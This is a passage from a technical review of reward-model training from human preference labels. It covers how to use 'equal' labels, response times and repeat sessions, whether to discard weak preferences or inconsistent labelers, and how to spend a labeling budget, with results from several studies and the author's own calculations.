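Learned thresholds beat the margin method by 2 points on average, scoring higher in 9 of 12 comparisons, lower in 2 and the same in 1. The differences ranged from −1.9 to 5.7 points, so a developer can't be sure of an improvement for a given model and dataset. The best of the three simpler methods in each comparison scored within 0.2 points of learned thresholds on average, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to pick. The experiment changed the loss for all grades at once, so it doesn't show how much the "equal" labels contributed.

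Afsharrad and colleagues also measured the size of the models' errors on RewardBench. The threshold model made 282 errors, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley-Terry, and its average score gap in the wrong direction was 0.50 instead of 3.83. The drop in errors is convincing, but the smaller gap is harder to interpret because the penalty on large thresholds also keeps the scores small. Dividing each model's gaps by their typical size would make the comparison fair.

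On 448 test pairs, the reward model trained jointly with its thresholds predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time, came within one grade 72.5% of the time, and came within two grades 92.9% of the time. Fitting thresholds to a finished reward model gave, at best, 16.1% exact and 78.1% within two grades. The thresholds should therefore be trained with the reward model from the start. How close 29.7% is to the best possible result depends on how often labelers would repeat their own grades.

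In a test with deliberately altered labels, shifting every label by one grade had little effect on the model. Its average score on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random also did little harm. A labeler who becomes more generous between sessions could therefore have a poor identity rate and still provide useful training data, if the shift is consistent.

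### Strength from response times

Developers often have no graded labels, but they may know how long each choice took. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times, or agreement among labelers, as a rough measure of preference strength. It uses only the order of the times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those from one labeler, because some people are slower than others.

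The method ranks each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end. If s₁, s₂, …, s_k are the predicted gaps between winners and losers in that order, the loss is

L = −Σ log[e^(s_j) / (e^(s_j) + … + e^(s_k) + 1)].

The loss trains the model to give each comparison a larger gap than all the slower ones and a gap above zero. With a single comparison, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

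For example, suppose a labeler takes 1.2 seconds to judge one pair and 2.3 seconds to judge another. If the model predicts gaps of 1.7 and 0.5, the ranking has a probability of 42%. If it predicts 0.5 and 1.7, the probability falls to 17% (own calculation), although the model still predicts both winners correctly. Training therefore moves the gap for the slow choice closer to zero, much as an "equal" label would.

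In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy using 61% to 83% as much data. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the response times, so it came from the information in those times. They also report gains on simulated control tasks and for language models, where they used labeler agreement to measure preference strength.

Real response times are harder to use. In the kidney study, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, which fits the idea that slow answers are less certain. But long texts take longer to read, and a labeler who barely reads them will be fast and unreliable. Grouping comparisons by labeler and text length would help with both problems. Developers should leave out times from repeat sessions, since a labeler who remembers a pair may answer quickly even if her preference is weak.

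Agreement among labelers is a reasonable measure of preference strength for a reward model that represents a whole population, but a poor one for a model of an individual's preferences, because people who disagree can each have a strong preference.

### When to keep "equal" labels

How much a tie contributes depends on what the developer wants to learn. The table shows how much information one pair provides about the size of its score gap (own calculation). Doubling the information halves the number of labels needed for the same precision. The calculation assumes that labelers follow the Rao-Kupper model, that evenly matched answers tie a third of the time, and that the trainer corrects for any shrinkage or inflation of the gap.

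| True gap | No "equal" option | Ties dropped | Target of one half | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.254 | 0.262 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

When two answers are evenly matched, ties add no information about the gap beyond what the decided labels provide. At a gap of 3, keeping ties roughly triples the information, because another win for the better answer is expected, while a tie is strong evidence that the gap isn't even larger. Training on ties with a target of one half provides at least 90% of the information that treating them as a third outcome does.

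Keeping ties is therefore worthwhile when the size of the reward matters, as it does when developers optimize a language model against it. The benefit is smaller if the only goal is to pick the better of two answers, which fits the modest changes in accuracy that Liu, Pan and colleagues found. In either case, the reward model also needs plenty of decided labels to learn which answers are better.

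The ties must also mean that the answers are close. In the second session of the invented table of 200 repeated pairs, labelers chose "equal" for 44% of the pairs they had first called equal, but for only 23% of the pairs that had first had a winner. The label is therefore informative, though unstable. If the two rates had been about the same, "equal" would have carried little information about the pair, and dropping it would have been safer. The other pairs first called equal split almost evenly, with 16 going to A and 14 to B, as a target of one half implies.

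Labelers can also skip the same difficult pairs in both sessions, which would make the "equal" labels look reliable. Developers should therefore drop ties that show the signs of skipping described earlier, and any "can't judge" labels.

Developers should treat ties from a wide equality band more cautiously than ties that labelers chose themselves. In the earlier example with a session error of 10 points, labelers preferred the clearer of two correct answers 93% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.6. With a band of ±25 points and a target of one half for ties, the model would learn a gap of only 0.3 (own calculation). Dropping those ties would instead greatly exaggerate the gap, because almost all the remaining labels favor the clearer answer. A developer who still has the original strengths should narrow the band or train on the strengths directly.

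## Discarding weak preferences and inconsistent labelers

After a repeat session, a developer may find that labels often change for some kinds of pairs or some labelers. Deleting those labels makes the remaining dataset more consistent but may produce a worse reward model, and there are few experiments on whether it does.

### Keeping only the strong preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* considered "slightly better" preferences too inconsistent and used only the "much better" pairs for its reward model, which left 291 of the 673 pairs that had a winner. In its three-day retest, participants preferred the same response again for 34 of the 46 pairs first labeled "much better" (73.9%), but for only 17 of the 29 first labeled "slightly better" (58.6%).

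The gap between the two rates is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +37 (own calculation). The interval treats the 75 comparisons as independent, although they come from ten people. If the more careful participants also said "much better" more often, part of the gap reflects differences between participants rather than strength of preference. Strong preferences are probably more stable than weak ones, so the direction of the gap is believable, but its size is very uncertain.

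The weak labels probably carried some information. About 18% of all judgments in the study were ties, so a labeler guessing at random with that tie rate would favor the same response again about 41% of the time. Labelers who had chosen "slightly better" did so 58.6% of the time, and guessing would produce a rate at least that high in only about 4% of such samples (own calculation).

The model of a lasting difference plus session error gives a rough idea of what the researchers lost. With a retest correlation of 0.5, and cut-offs that reproduce the study's shares of ties, slight preferences and strong ones, the model predicts repeat rates of 71% for "much better" and 52% for "slightly better". Both are close to the observed rates. In this model, a "much better" label matches the participant's lasting preference 91% of the time and a "slightly better" label 71% of the time. (The earlier conversion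 put the first figure at about 85%, because it treats both answers as equally reliable. Here the first answer was a strong one, while the second could be anything.)

| Labels used for training | Information |
|---|---|
| "Much better" only | 0.240 |
| All winners, equal weight | 0.285 |
| All winners, half weight for "slightly better" | 0.319 |

Keeping the weak labels adds 19% on the information measure introduced earlier, and giving them half weight adds 33% (own calculation). This is consistent with the finding that a band can help, because the study's "about the same" option had already removed the closest pairs, and also discarding the weak labels went well beyond the best band.

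### What the accuracy figure covers

The reward model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" labels. Always choosing the response written without memory would have scored 55.0%, and the best automatic evaluator scored 59.6%. The researchers tested the model on people whose labels were not in its training data, so the improvement is unlikely to come from memorizing individual tastes.

But they removed the weak preferences from the test data as well as the training data, so the published accuracy doesn't show how well the model predicts them. The model's accuracy on all pairs with a winner would be 60% if it did no better than chance on the 382 omitted pairs, and 72% if it reached the 71% ceiling for those pairs (own calculation).

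The 291 pairs are also an unusual selection. For each participant, a language model screened 100 pairs of responses and picked the 15 where the participant's memories made the largest difference. The "much better" pairs are 35% of the resulting judgments that passed the quality checks. A reward model in use would also have to score ordinary pairs, including many where the person would barely notice a difference.

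Discarding weak preferences partly selects for participants who use strong ratings more readily. Of two people who feel equally strongly, one may call most of her preferences "much better" and the other almost none. The filter would keep most of the first person's labels and hardly any of the second's. On average, 3.3 of each participant's 9.4 judgments remained (own calculation), so some people may have had no influence on the model. Keeping the strongest third of each person's preferences would reduce this problem, though the selection would be crude with so few judgments per person.

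Strong preferences may also concern different features of a response than weak ones. In the fitted model, the number of headings and the length of the response had the largest weights. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of headings multiplied the odds of winning by 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the same increase in the relevance of the retrieved memories (own calculation from the reported weights). People might give "much better" labels for differences in headings and length, which are visible at a glance, and "slightly better" labels for subtler differences, such as whether a response assumes too much about them. The researchers don't report a fit to the weak pairs, so this is only a possibility.

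Keeping only the comparisons about which the model is most confident also raises accuracy but reduces coverage. The model's accuracy rose to 83.7% on the most confident half of the comparisons and 88.8% on the most confident quarter. A developer can apply this filter to new pairs because it uses only the model's output, whereas the "much better" filter requires asking the person first.

### Testing the decision

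To find out whether weak pairs help or hurt, a developer can train one model on only the strong preferences, a second on all preferences, and a third on all preferences with the weak ones given half weight, then test all three on the same held-out people. She should report accuracy on strong and weak pairs separately, since the model trained only on strong pairs could be more accurate than the others on strong pairs but less accurate on weak ones.

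Comparing only the 291 strong pairs with the full set of 673 would not separate the effect of label quality from the effect of having fewer labels, so it also makes sense to train a model on 291 pairs drawn at random from the 673. If the model trained on the strong pairs does better than this one but worse than the model trained on the full set, the strong pairs have better labels, but there are too few of them.

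Such a test could detect only fairly large effects in a study of this size. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the test pairs, their accuracy must differ by about 6 percentage points with 291 test pairs, or about 4 with 673, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (own calculation).

Weak labels could also do more harm in one step of this study than in the other. The researchers first gave a language model ten labeled comparisons at a time and asked it to propose criteria that explained the choices. They then fitted a weight for each criterion. Fitting averages over many labels, so random errors partly cancel. The first step is more sensitive to wrong labels, because a language model can usually invent a reason for one. On the assumptions above, a batch of ten "much better" labels would contain about one wrong label, compared with two in a batch drawn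 from all labels that picked a winner (own calculation). Using the strong pairs to find the criteria and all the pairs to fit the weights might therefore work better than using the same pairs for both steps.

### Dropping pairs whose label reversed

With two labels for each pair, a developer can drop every pair whose label reversed, but this inflates the preference gap that a reward model learns. Suppose a labeler picks A over B with a probability of 75% each time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry formula. Her two labels are both A 56% of the time and both B 6% of the time. A therefore wins 90% of the pairs that remain, so a reward model trained on them learns a gap of 2.2.

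Keeping only matching labels squares the odds that one answer is preferred, which doubles the reward gap between the two answers, whatever its original size (own calculation, assuming independent labels and no ties). The ranking of the answers doesn't change, but a language model trained to maximize these rewards would treat a mild preference as a firm one. Keeping both labels, even when they disagree, avoids this problem and requires no extra labeling.

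### Removing inconsistent people

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some unstable labels reflect no preference and shouldn't be used in training. Their evidence comes from the scores for chatbot replies in PRISM and the harm ratings in PluriHarms.

With the 15-point allowance described earlier, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM counted as inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical replies. In the other 71, the replies differed, sometimes only slightly, so different scores may have been fair. When the researchers also required both replies to come from the same chatbot, 44 cases remained, with an average score difference of 35 points.

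The researchers selected these 44 cases from pairs whose scores differed by 15 points or more, so all of them are inconsistent by design. To calculate how often people contradict themselves, we would also need the number of identical items that got similar scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as showing no real preference, mostly because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores. These included all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, partly because the type of content was one of the things they considered when classifying. A developer could leave greetings out of the dataset without deciding which people to trust.

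The researchers didn't use repeats in their main test of filtering. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected among the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within a theme as across themes. The researchers then split the raters at the median ratio.

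This ratio doesn't measure test-retest reliability. Suppose five prompts about burglary range from a question about how locks work to a request for a plan. One rater gives all five a 90, and another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in order of danger. If both raters' scores are equally spread across all the prompts they rate, the second rater gets the higher ratio, even though she might give the same ratings a month later. The filter can therefore penalize people for distinguishing mild requests from serious ones.

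According to the paper's summary, filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The summary also reports a shift of over 13 points in mean ratings, but in the more detailed analysis, 13.19 points is how much more harmful the consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be than the inconsistent half did. Removing the inconsistent half would shift the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points (own calculation).

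The flips come from a simulation in which panels of five raters voted on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half gave a different majority label for 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half did so for 11. Some flips would also have occurred if the researchers had split the raters at random. When 53 of 100 people call a prompt harmful, a random half of the 100 will lean the other way about a quarter of the time (own calculation). Repeating the simulation with random halves would show how many of the 17 flips are due to the filter.

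Still, the two halves clearly differ in their views. The ratio correlates at −0.65 with a person's mean harm rating, so people with scattered ratings tend to be more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. It could equally mean that strict raters condemn whole themes, while permissive ones judge prompt by prompt. If so, the filter mainly replaces one moral outlook with another.

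### Whose preferences remain

A labeler who changes her answer may still have a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the argument that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that we can measure, and that training on it can be reasonable. They accept this for judgments that people construct on the spot from relevant considerations, but not when there is no preference behind the variation or when the variation follows something irrelevant, such as the wording.

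A short retest can't reliably distinguish a labeler with weak preferences from one who answers at random. A labeler who has a 75% chance of choosing her preferred response in every pair repeats her answer 62.5% of the time, while one who tosses a coin repeats it 50% of the time. In a retest of 20 pairs, the first labeler has about an 18% chance of repeating ten or fewer answers, and ten is the coin-tosser's average (own calculation).

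Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person for estimating individual consistency. That is enough to detect a labeler who answers at random on easy pairs, but not enough to support a strict cut-off. A developer who removed everyone who repeated fewer than 14 of 20 labels would lose 9% of the labelers whose true identity rate is 80% and keep 42% of those whose true rate is 65% (own calculation).

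Removing inconsistent labelers also changes the mix of opinions. For example, 70 labelers might prefer cautious answers and 30 might prefer frank ones, and the frank group might find the comparisons harder. If the filter removes 10% of the first group and half of the second, the share who prefer frank answers falls from 30% to 19% (own calculation). A reward model trained on the remaining labels then represents the original group less well, even though the labels are more consistent.

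Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether their filter would single out recognizable groups. Age, education, politics and several other traits explained very little of the variation in their ratio. This is reassuring, but their filter still removes permissive raters, which can happen without changing the demographic mix.

The same analysis suggests that the harm theme matters more than the individual. Differences between harm themes accounted for about half of the variation that these traits left unexplained, and differences between individuals accounted for 11% (own calculation from the reported variances). Some themes may contain a wider range of prompts, which would raise the ratio for everyone. But if the pattern also holds for real retests, rewriting the instructions for a few difficult topics would help more than dismissing labelers.

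Weighting labelers is usually better than excluding them here too. If a labeler repeats 90% of her labels on a form with two options, each label has an edge over chance of 0.89. The edge is 0.63 at a repeat rate of 70% and 0.45 at 60%. The best weights are proportional to the edge, so a labeler at 60% should count half as much as one at 90%. If the training code can't use weights, removing one labeler from a team whose other members repeat 90% of their labels increases the information only if she repeats less than 60% of hers (own calculation, assuming independent errors and similar pairs for everyone).

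Few studies report the effect of removing inconsistent labelers. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the effect on reward models as an open question, and in the translation study, removing inconsistent raters barely changed the reward models. Excluding a labeler is easiest to justify when they fail on pairs with an obvious answer, because a minority opinion or a weak preference can't explain those errors.

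### Training on pairs that people agree about

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested discarding doubtful pairs more directly in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using crowdworkers' judgments of which of two short clips showed the better attempt. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label.

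The first round had 200 pairs, and the researchers removed 27 for which "cannot tell" was the most common answer. They then trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, on 100 random pairs, or on the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement. The table gives the robot's performance as a share of what it achieved with the task's true reward.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
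|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on random pairs worked better than training on high-agreement pairs on two tasks, by a wide margin for walking. High-agreement pairs did better on running, but by less than one standard deviation. Low-agreement pairs did worst on every task. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that training only on high-agreement examples doesn't meaningfully improve performance.

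This agreement is between people, and nobody judged the same pair twice. With 50 votes, even a pair that splits people 60 to 40 gets the right majority label about 92% of the time (own calculation), so the low-agreement labels were much less noisy than single labels would be. The experiment therefore mostly shows what a model loses when it never sees close pairs. With one label per pair, removing doubtful labels would also remove a lot of noise, and filtering might work better.

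Ties may explain part of the result. Robots trained on the preferences of a scripted labeler, which never called a tie in the first round, did worse than those trained on the crowd's preferences on all three tasks, with scores of 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96. The researchers suggest that the crowd did better because it expressed weaker preferences, including ties. A set chosen for high agreement contains fewer of these than a random set, which keeps a mixture of weak and strong preferences. This explanation would fit the finding that reward models become overconfident when they are trained only on labels that aren't ties.

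Higher agreement didn't guarantee good results later in training either. Over ten rounds of feedback, agreement between the crowdworkers rose from poor to moderate, but after the last round, the robots trained on their labels fell behind those trained by the scripted labeler, scoring 0.61 on standing compared with 0.96. By then many clips showed fairly competent attempts, and the crowd could no longer guide the robot as precisely.

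The comparison of high-agreement, random and low-agreement pairs used one round of feedback on mostly random movements, so it is weak evidence about language models. The tighter regret bound that Luo and colleagues derive doesn't support deleting every weak pair either. It requires only that the best answer usually beats each alternative clearly, so two mediocre answers can be arbitrarily close.

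### Spending the budget on more answers

A developer can pay for repeat labels instead of deleting unstable ones. If a labeler has a 20% chance of error each time she judges a pair, and her errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong 10.4% of the time. She needs to give a third answer only when the first two differ, which happens for 32% of pairs, so she gives an average of 2.3 answers per pair (own calculation).

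The answers have to be independent. If she remembers her first choice and repeats it on half the pairs, the majority is wrong 15.2% of the time. Repeats also have to compete with new pairs for the same money. The table shows what 3,000 answers can buy at an error rate of 20%, with information expressed as the equivalent number of perfect labels (own calculation):

| Use of 3,000 answers | Pairs labeled | Labels that are right | Equivalent perfect labels |
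|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per pair | 3,000 | 80% | 1,080 |
| Two answers, third if they differ | 1,293 | 90% | 811 |
| Two answers, drop the pair if they differ | 1,020 kept | 94% | 794 |
| Three answers, take the majority | 1,000 | 90% | 627 |

For training, labeling new pairs once is the best of these options, although it produces the least accurate labels. It beats collecting three answers per pair at any error rate below 50%. Dropping the pairs with differing answers leaves a set in which 94% of the labels are right, but it discards 960 answers that the developer has paid for. The calculation assumes that new pairs are available and cost no more than repeats.

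Errors in a test set's labels make real differences between models look smaller. If one reward model is 5 points more accurate than another, the measured difference is 3 points on labels that are 80% right and 4 points on majority-vote labels that are 90% right (own calculation). It makes sense to collect repeat labels for the test set first.

Repeated answers from one person reduce only that person's session error. A reward model for a whole population also requires averaging over lasting differences between people. Suppose these differences and the session error each have a variance of 1. Averaging one answer from each of three people then gives an error variance of 0.67, while averaging three answers from one person gives 1.33 (own calculation). For a general reward model, new labelers are at least as good as repeats, and usually better.

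Broukhim and colleagues estimated how many raters are needed to score single chatbot responses reliably. With one rater, the intraclass correlation was 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text, which is poor by common standards. Averaging the scores of three or four raters gave moderate reliability. With about nine, the correlation reached 0.81 for audio, which is good, and 0.74 for text, just below the usual cut-off of 0.75 for good reliability. By their formula, reaching that cut-off would take seven raters for audio and ten for text (own calculation).

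Collecting nine ratings per response would be expensive for a training set. As explained earlier, consistent scores also don't guarantee a consistent choice between two answers to the same prompt. Each person rated a response only once, so the figures don't show how much of the disagreement is session error, which a retest would reveal.

Broukhim and colleagues therefore suggest assigning more raters to unclear pairs, which is the opposite of discarding them. They used the gap between a language model's scores for the two responses to predict how clear a pair would be. A single human rating picked the same winner as the full panel for 76% to 78% of prompts where the gap was widest, and for 49% to 52% where it was narrowest. Their rule assigns two raters to prompts with a wide gap and three to the rest, so the wide-gap prompts need a third fewer ratings.

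This works only if the language model can predict, at least roughly, which pairs people will find difficult. In the memory study, GPT-5.2 predicted which response a participant would prefer and stated its confidence on a scale up to 100. Its confidence averaged 76.6 when it was right and 73.8 when it was wrong, and so would have been nearly useless for deciding which pairs needed more answers. A developer should test such a rule on a few hundred pairs with several human labels each before relying on it.

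Extra labelers also could not have answered the memory study's central question. Participants judged responses based on their own memories, and nobody else could say which response they would rather receive. In that situation, asking the same person again is the only way to get a more accurate label. The "slightly better" pairs would have been the best to repeat first, because a second answer is most likely to change the result for those pairs.
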